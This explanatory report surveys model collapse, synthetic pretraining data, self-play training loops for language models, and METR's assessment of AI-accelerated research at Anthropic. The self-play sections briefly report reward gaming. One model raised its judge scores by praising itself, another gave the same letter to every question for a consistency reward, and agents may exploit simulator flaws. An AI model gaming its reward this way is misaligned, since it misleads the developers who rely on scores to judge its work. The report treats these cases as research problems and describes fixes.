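Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing the data is unrealistic, since old web pages aren't deleted when new ones appear. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote as many stories as the original set contained. When these replaced the previous stories, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of text. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. Models trained on a larger set of only synthetic stories still got worse, but more slowly, as expected from the bell curve.

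The sampling method mattered as well. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, made the replaced-data models decline faster. (The "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic, because OpenAI's models had written TinyStories.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues got similar results for models that generate the shapes of molecules. But their image models, trained on photographs of faces, kept getting worse even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly. Details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

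The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues had written that developers must preserve access to the original data, and their test with 10 per cent of it supported this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, which is a modest standard. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained on accumulated data was worse than one trained only on real data. This is to be expected when nobody filters the synthetic text, because keeping the old data prevents most of the loss but adds nothing new.

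### Does a small share still do harm?

In October 2024, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that mixing real and synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic.

Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With only real data, the test error has two parts, and more data can reduce both. Adding synthetic data creates a third part, ζ. In the simplest case, as the dataset grows, ζ approaches p² × Δ, where p is the synthetic share and Δ measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data can't remove this part if p stays the same. They also found that this part can be greater in larger models, though the effect may reverse beyond a very large size.

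The formula is less alarming than the summary. Because the synthetic share is squared, a share of 1 per cent leaves an error only one ten-thousandth as large as wholly synthetic data would. That error sets a floor, but a developer would notice it only after nearly all other errors had gone. "Synthetic" here also means any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By that definition, human-written forum posts are synthetic if the test consists of legal documents. The proof therefore describes the error caused by mismatched data in general, and it doesn't cover the possibility that a rewritten page is better training material than the original.

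Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this on more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion weights and 200 billion training tokens. The results depended on the kind of synthetic text. They saw no sign of collapse when they trained on web pages that a model had rephrased, and mixing these pages with ordinary web text worked better than web text alone. Training only on new "textbooks", which a model had written using only keywords or outlines from the web, gave notably worse predictions, much as the collapse papers would suggest.

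These experiments covered only one round, in which a model trained on another model's text. They don't show what would happen after ten rounds, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still concludes that long-term use of synthetic data can limit the benefits of scale. But the experiments by Kang and colleagues resemble the way developers use synthetic text much more closely than a regression theorem does.

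### Synthetic text in pretraining

Developers mostly use synthetic text to get more training data out of human text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page in clearer prose or as questions and answers. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, many recent major models rely on some form of this.

Kang and colleagues found that, when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent. Text generated by a model with 70 billion weights was no more useful than text from one with 8 billion. But the comparison used unfiltered web pages, so part of the gain may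 come from cleaning up bad writing, which a good filter could also do.

Rephrasing saves less human text than training time. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rewriting each document 32 times worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining the rewrites into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised this to 1.80 times. The advantage of the long documents grew with the number of rewrites. Even 1.8 times is less than one year's growth in datasets at the historical rate.

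The same approach can help a model learn the contents of a small specialised collection, which ordinary training does badly. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), presents EntiGraph, a method that turns a small set of documents into a large and varied synthetic one for further training. The source collection was 10,000 times smaller than the smallest that recent work had used to adapt a model to a subject. This could matter for a company's manuals or a little-studied field, where crawling the web would not find more text.

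In these methods the writer is often a different and stronger model. A purer test appears in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, work that also forms part of the dissertation. They allowed no teacher and no text beyond a fixed collection:

1. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on the collection and searched the collection for pairs of related documents.
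2. They trained the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. They had it write new documents from the existing ones, and trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

For example, when given a real post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines. According to the paper, the method works because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and misses what related documents have in common, even though that information is already in the collection.

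The smaller experiment used 10 billion tokens of real text, with enough compute to train on 200 billion. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7 per cent on question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens added 2.3 points, while 200 billion tokens of real text would have added 5.5. The synthetic text therefore gave 42 per cent of the gain from 20 times more real data. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and enough compute to train on one trillion, it gave 48 per cent, though the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text. Yang's dissertation gives 58 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights.

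An automated check found factual errors in 8.7 per cent of the synthetic documents in the larger experiment and 15.1 per cent in the smaller one, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents. The comparison between models matched the number of training tokens but did not count the computation used to write the synthetic text. The gain might also be smaller when measured against a model tuned for repeated data as Kim and colleagues recommend.

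*It's All Training* goes furthest in replacing web text. Its dataset, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and models expand about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million weights trained only on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than matched models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. The matched models had received extra training in answering questions, so the gap wasn't only due to format. The SYNTH model did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

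This result may be consistent with the finding that purely synthetic sets have no advantage, because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict varied human text, while the SYNTH tests mostly ask questions, which is what SYNTH consists of. The SYNTH team also varied the type, style and difficulty of the questions, because a single template tends to produce monotonous text. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, an earlier model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, had that weakness, and its successors again included selected web pages. Nobody has yet published a purely synthetic training method that works for models as large as the leading ones.

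### What people still supply

Synthetic text mainly reduces the need for one of the four kinds of human input, data. A developer can get more out of each human document and can produce formats that are rare on the web, such as worked reasoning. But the process still starts from human text. Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH and chose which topics were important enough to include. A leading AI model, itself trained on human writing, supplied the examples of good answers. SYNTH's makers also had to add documents about recent events, because rewriting old articles can't supply information about what happened after they were written.

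Synthetic text can also replace some human judgement, as model-written examples did in Olmo 3's later training. People still choose the source documents, the instructions for the model that writes the text, and the tests of its output, although some newer systems invent their own problems.

These methods hardly change the need for research labour, since people devised all of them. Yang's dissertation treats the search for better training algorithms as a separate problem from the supply of data. Training on generated text takes more chips and electricity, because one model has to write the text before another can train on it.

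## Can a system set its own tasks and keep improving?

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is the clearest case of a system that improved by working on tasks it set itself. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the leading program in each. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AlphaZero with its predecessor, AlphaGo, which learned from human games as well as self-play.

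### Why the loop works in a game

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of each game, which determine who has won. They gave it no human games, opening moves or advice on strategy. Its neural network started with random weights, so at first it played more or less at random. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Training repeated three steps:

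1. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore hundreds of continuations, and chose a move on that basis.
2. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner.
3. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the final result.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate. The opponent improves at the same rate because it is the same network. Mistakes in the network's evaluation can't change who won.

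Computers can also play games quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or more than 1,300 a second. Generating them took 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. AlphaZero needed no human data beyond the rules and no human judgement of its moves, but it still depended on its developers' research and hardware.

### Problems for a language model

Two papers from 2025 applied this idea to language models: *Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, and *R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues. The "zero" means that the methods use no human-written problems or answers. Both methods start from a pretrained model, so they still depend on a huge amount of human text.

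In Absolute Zero, one model both sets programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, if a program doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to find the input that gives 13. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer, much as the rules of chess determine who won. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. For other problems, the reward for setting them is higher the less often the model solves them. Training uses the rewards for both setting and solving problems to update the same weights.

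R-Zero works without an interpreter. It uses two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how a round works:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Only the Challenger's weights change.
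2. The updated Challenger writes a new set of questions. A filter removes those on which the Solver's answers agree too much or too little.
3. The Solver trains on the remaining questions, with its own most common answer treated as correct.

For example, if five of ten attempts give the same answer, the Challenger receives a reward of 0.5, the highest possible. If nine do, it receives 0.1.

Li and colleagues compared both methods on two small pretrained Alibaba models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The table shows average scores on seven maths tests.

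| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| After Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| After R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The R-Zero gains came from very little training. The figures are for three rounds, each with only 5 training steps for the Challenger and 15 for the Solver.

A majority vote is a much weaker check than an interpreter because it selects the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the Solver answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the vote is a better guide than a single attempt. But if the Solver is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time, and training on it will usually make the Solver worse.

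Researchers have reported conflicting side effects from R-Zero. In one experiment, the 8-billion-weight model's score on a strict test of following instructions fell from 43.1 to 37.6 per cent. In another, the score on the same kind of test rose from 46.4 to 50.5 per cent. The team with the better result stopped training before the average score began to fall, which may explain part of the difference.

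### Tasks without a right answer

R-Zero's vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It can't pick the best of ten essays, because they will all be different. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to extend self-play to writing, advice and conversation.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use hints. A Proposer model writes a request and a short hint, and a Generator model answers the request with and without the hint. The researchers then calculate how much less probable the hint makes the Generator's original answer:

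δ = the average, over the tokens of the original answer, of log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)

A δ of 0.05, a typical value in the final training data, means that the hint makes each token about 5 per cent less probable on average. If the Generator doesn't need help or the hint is useless, δ is close to zero. Training rewards the Proposer for a high δ and penalises long hints and repetitive questions. The Generator then trains to prefer the answer it produced with the hint.

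Nobody checks whether that answer is better. As a precaution, Huang and colleagues train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint that changes the answer drastically may have given away the solution. They also prove that the method works in an idealised case, but the proof holds only if the hinted answers are usually better.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been fine-tuned. The Llama model improved most at conversation, from 24.1 to 27.9, while the Qwen model got slightly worse at conversation but better at maths. People also influenced the tasks, because the Proposer's instructions list the kinds of request to write and limit maths and logic to about one in six requests.

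Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, add a third model, a Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. The Challenger earns more when the Solver scores badly, and the Solver earns more when it scores well. If the Judge never changes, the Solver can improve only until the Judge stops being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. So the Judge also trains in every round, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how it was produced:

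- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer questions.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by having a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. The Solver's answer won 88 per cent of comparisons in the first round and about 66 per cent later on. The assembled answer won 21 per cent in the first round, so at first most labels favouring it were wrong and the Judge's reliable training came from the other kind of pair. The assembled answer won more than half of its comparisons from the fourth round, and 70 to 80 per cent later on.

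The 4-billion-weight model kept improving for all ten rounds. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. The model still reached 52.7 and 16.4 with a Judge that never changed, so more than half of each gain did not depend on training the Judge. Training the Judge mattered mainly after the third round, when the version with the fixed Judge stopped improving.

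This method relied on more outside data than "zero data" suggests. The Judge started as a reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data curated by people and AI together. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. They tested models of up to 8 billion weights. Apart from an additional test on a small fine-tuned Llama model, they used only models that had not yet been fine-tuned. Such models can improve a lot just by learning to answer in a useful form, so finished chatbots may not improve as much.

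### Why the gains stop

Most of these loops stop helping after a few rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Chu and colleagues found that R-Zero peaked in round 2, and Li and colleagues found that it usually levelled off or got worse after round 3. All three teams were proposing improvements to R-Zero, so they had reason to show its weaknesses, but their results are similar. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found the same pattern with another self-training method. A 7-billion-weight maths model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and later rounds added little or did harm.

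Wang and colleagues tried to measure when the loop runs out of new material. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then tested how well it predicted the next round's. Their measure is the model's average prediction error on the new material minus its average error on the old. It reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. From then on, the Solver was mostly training on things it could already produce, which they show resembles training a model to copy its own most confident answers. They recommend stopping when the measure stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

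The measure doesn't distinguish useful novelty from noise, because random text would also be hard to predict. A value near zero is therefore stronger evidence for stopping than a high value is for continuing.

Li and colleagues identified one reason why the material runs out. R-Zero's questions became more repetitive as training went on, even though its penalty for similar questions fell, which suggested growing variety. The penalty applied only to questions that looked alike within a batch, so the Challenger could return to questions from earlier rounds. It could also reword a problem about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels, which requires the same calculation.

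The R-Diverse method keeps a record of past questions and has another model turn each question into a short program. Questions with similar programs count as repeats, even if their wording differs. This raised the smaller model's maths average to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. Tracking repeats this way helps, though five rounds is a short run.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Cisco studied outright collapse in *Survive or Collapse* (2026). They separately varied which self-made tasks could enter the training set and how the solver earned its reward. Strict control over the tasks kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one that rewarded the solver just for agreeing with itself. None of the rewards kept training stable without that control.

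They also found that giving the proposer access to correct answers could make collapse happen faster. When the solver was rewarded only for consistency, it settled on consistent but wrong answers most quickly if the tasks were clean and well-formed. Filtering the tasks is therefore a separate problem from checking the answers. The J-Zero results are compatible with this. That method also filters its tasks, and its fixed Judge limited how far the Solver could improve but didn't make it collapse.

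*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a simpler example of collapse. A model with 1.5 billion weights answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions and earned rewards for consistent answers. It mostly settled on the same letter for every question, which made its answers consistent but useless. A bonus for trying other letters could prevent this. But in some tests, a bonus large enough to prevent the collapse was too small to reverse it, so it matters how early a developer notices the problem.

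Tying part of the reward to a factual check also helps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software environments will respond to an agent's actions, and used another model to judge the predictions. The first model learned to raise its scores by praising itself. The developers then separated each prediction from any surrounding text before judging it, and based part of the reward on rules that the judge couldn't influence.

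### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

A model that mostly learns to repeat its own best answers may not be gaining new abilities. Researchers have debated whether this happens in reinforcement learning generally, including training on problems that people wrote.

The usual test lets a model attempt each problem k times and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and the trained model solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the original model 10 per cent. With 100 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

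Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that the training made existing ways of reasoning more likely and added no new ones.

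Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved at any number of attempts they tested. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models outperformed their original versions.

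Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. AlphaZero's untrained network could in principle have played a brilliant game by luck. If it chose randomly among 30 options per move, the chance of picking 40 particular moves in a row would be about 1 in 10⁵⁹. Training made such play routine, and nobody would say the untrained network already knew how to play chess. Small increases in the probability of good moves can add up to a new skill if training continues long enough and the results remain a reliable guide to which moves are good.

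The short runs of self-play seem mostly to have taught language models to use their existing abilities better. In the G-Zero experiments, training on 100 pairs of answers produced more than 40 per cent of the eventual maths gain, and only about one pair in ten involved maths. A model could hardly learn much new mathematics from so little maths, but it could learn to set out its steps more carefully. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation.

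### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoid this question by not using a pretrained model. They use two small networks that start with random weights, a generator and a learner, and neither trains on human text or other natural data.

The generator writes short computer programs, and a simple simulated machine runs them. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner trains to predict the next byte, as a language model learns to predict the next token.

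The machine is a universal Turing machine, so with enough time and memory it could do any calculation that a computer can. Its language has eight basic instructions, such as "add one", "print" and "repeat", and ten shortcuts for common combinations. One program, `+[.++]`, sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, producing 1, 3, 5 and so on. Any string of instructions will run, so the generator can start with random strings.

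Most random programs produce nothing worth learning, so the generator needs a reward for finding better ones. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict. But random bytes are always hard to predict, and the learner gains nothing from them. They chose a reward based on how the learner's weights have been changing:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ)⟩|

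Here L(y) is the learner's prediction error on a program's output y, and ∇L(y) lists how quickly that error changes as each weight changes. θ is the current weights, and θ_past is the weights from halfway through the training so far. P adjusts the scale for each weight. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

Ignoring P, suppose the learner has only two weights, which have recently changed by (3, 0). An output that would change them by a further (2, 0) earns a reward of 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. Random bytes might change them by (0, 2), which earns 0. Output that the learner already predicts perfectly wouldn't change the weights, so it also earns 0. The reward favours material that the learner hasn't mastered but that builds on what it has been learning.

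In each round, the learner trains on a mixture of new programs, slightly altered versions of successful ones, and older programs, which help to prevent forgetting. The generator then trains to write more of the programs that earned high rewards. By round 512 it had found programs that produce Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Cowsik and colleagues found no such programs among 164 million random ones.

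They then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on. Scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better, and guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes scores 8. With one million weights, the learner scored 5.34 on web text, compared with 7.75 for one trained on random programs. It scored 4.16 on computer code and 2.29 on DNA. But 5.34 is still a poor score for text, since a simple table of how often each character occurs in English would score between 4 and 5.

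Prediction error fell in a regular way with larger models and longer training. For each kind of data, it followed the formula L = E + A × C⁻ᵇ, where C is the training compute and E is the minimum error. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much compute cut the error above E by about 25 per cent. Other researchers' results for models trained directly on text give values of b between 0.048 and 0.099. The self-play model therefore improved at a similar or faster rate, but its predictions started out much worse and its error was approaching a higher minimum.

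The learner also picked up some general skills. After seeing enough examples of a task, it could reverse a string of bytes or look up values in a list with almost perfect accuracy, without further training. It did worse on text and code, but better on images, music and speech, than a model trained on sequences from artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language.

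Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by separating two kinds of information. Patterns such as repetition and nesting occur in many kinds of data, and a model can learn them from programs. But a system that has no contact with the world can't discover facts about our particular world, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France, through any amount of computation. Cowsik and colleagues therefore don't expect their method to replace natural data.

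Self-play might still work as a preliminary stage before training on real data. A learner with 24.4 million weights needed 421 million tokens to finish learning from real images when it started with weights from self-play, compared with 588 million when it started with random weights. For audio, it needed 320 million instead of 496 million. By the end, the difference in quality had become small. These token counts leave out the self-play itself, which had a budget of 34 billion tokens, though developers could reuse the same starting model many times.

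All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. The researchers also used real text and DNA to choose some training settings, and picked the reward after trying several in small experiments. The result is an important proof of concept that a model can learn something useful about human data without training on it, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a chatbot this way.

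### Learning from experience in the world

A system could learn about the world by acting in it instead of reading about it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think learning from human data alone is reaching its limits, because a system that imitates people can't discover much that people don't know. An agent that acts and observes the results has a source of data that grows as the agent becomes more capable.

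They propose four changes:

- Agents would learn continuously over months or years, not from short, separate conversations.
- They would act through computers, instruments and sensors as well as through conversation.
- Their rewards would come from the effects of their actions.
- They would reason in whatever way works best, including ways that people don't use.

The change to rewards matters most for making AI systems independent of people. A chatbot that gives health advice currently learns from people's ratings of its answers. Silver and Sutton suggest that it could instead learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and exercise. A rater may reject good advice because it sounds strange, but later measurements can show that it worked. The user would still choose the goal and could correct the system if it was optimising the wrong thing.

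Progress so far has been mostly in software, where actions take few resources and programs can check many of the results. Chen and colleagues' Agent0 extends self-play from reasoning problems to tasks that require tools. One agent sets increasingly difficult tasks for another, without external training data. Qwen-AgentWorld instead learns to simulate the environments in which agents act. A good simulator could let agents practice with fewer resources, but the agents might also learn to exploit its mistakes.

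Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its developers release it, remains a separate problem. Training on new material can damage what a model already knows. Self-play methods often deal with this by mixing in old material. In R-Diverse, for example, old material makes up 30 per cent of the Solver's training data. A system in constant use would have to decide what to keep and what to replace over a much longer period.

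Some models already change their weights while in use. In a method from Song and colleagues, a model writes five problems similar to the user's question, along with solutions, and trains briefly on them before answering. This raised average maths scores by 5.8 to 7.2 percentage points across several small models. But the method uses a fresh set of added weights for each question, so the model doesn't accumulate knowledge across questions.

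The main objection to learning from experience is that most real tasks don't provide a quick and reliable reward. AlphaZero could learn even though its reward came only at the end of each game, because it could play millions of games. A company might wait five years to learn whether a strategy worked, and by then many other things would have affected the result. It can't repeat those five years a million times to find out which decisions mattered.

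Developers can use another model to judge the work sooner, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might distract from quality. The models chose the better answer only 36 to 54 per cent of the time without explicit criteria, no better overall than chance, and 64 to 84 per cent of the time with them. The test was deliberately difficult, but a model trained against a judge will tend to find the same weaknesses.

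Human examples still help a system generate more varied tasks to practise. When Yu and colleagues asked leading models to write 1,000 requests without examples, even the most varied set covered the equivalent of only about 12 distinct types. Using examples from a collection of 175 human-written tasks raised this to about 29.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found that most deal with tasks a program can check, such as maths and coding. Scientific research is much harder to score, because useful feedback is rare and often arrives late. Sometimes researchers don't know how to judge a result until they have done many more experiments.

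## How much of AI research does AI now do?

AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, even without a reliable way to score research. Most published figures on how much this helps come from the companies themselves. The main outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI.

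Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers work faster and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined test scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the growth of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

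METR studied records of the unreleased models but never tried the models themselves. It neither requested nor received access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share.

METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence to make public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where its conclusions depended on missing material, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

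METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The worry is fair in general, but in this case METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had given the public in August.

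### Twice as fast at what?

METR's main benchmark analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. Changing the difficulty assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

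| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| With other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it draws on interviews and redacted evidence as well as benchmarks. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The researchers chose these numbers by judgement, not by formula, although some accounts present them as a confidence interval. Most of the team supported "about twice", but some members disagreed.

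The drop to 1.4 matters because Anthropic's models had improved rather slowly before late 2025. A company that is behind can speed up by catching up with its rivals, without the whole field moving faster. METR lists the slow start as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. Suppose a company that gains 10 points a year also makes a one-time jump of 9 points. After a year it has gained 19 points and seems to be moving 1.9 times as fast. After two years it has gained 29 points instead of 20, so the apparent speed-up has shrunk to 1.45 times. A single jump therefore explains less of the fast progress the longer that progress lasts.

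Scores from the unreleased models helped METR tell these cases apart, a check that outsiders who follow only public releases can't do. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The scores made a lasting change in pace look more likely. They are also why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

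All these figures describe well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with tests that a solution must pass. The index may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, and developers may have tuned their models to the kinds of questions it contains. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated changes in models' practical usefulness.

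### What caused the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, and the rate of increase had not risen enough to explain the change.

The acceleration could have several other causes. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New data or a research breakthrough could also have helped. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks such factors may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that progress seems to have become easier for a time because reinforcement learning gave large gains for the effort researchers put in.

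METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. This estimate has much weaker support than the finding about benchmark scores, because METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent is redacted.

This figure is AI's share of the increase in the pace of research, not the share of all research that AI does. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI is then responsible for 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent, of current progress. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the same guess makes AI responsible for 0.32 out of 1.4, or about 23 per cent.

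Even these lower figures describe how much progress would be lost without AI, not AI's share of the work, since much more would be lost without the people. METR found that AI working entirely on its own had not yet made any highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training. But staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon.

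The interviews suggest how AI assistance can speed up research. One researcher said that programming an idea once took up to two days, so some experiments never happened. With AI doing the programming, people tried far more ideas. People still chose the ideas and interpreted the results, but they had more results to learn from.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The next section discusses whether a twofold speed-up could sustain itself.

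### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote in a post that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

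This reason is plausible, since any competitor would value a working method for speeding up AI research. But withholding the details leaves the public without the evidence for the report's most consequential claim. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, found the conclusions convincing but also wanted far more concrete evidence.

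Anthropic's statements in August show why outside access can still be useful. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

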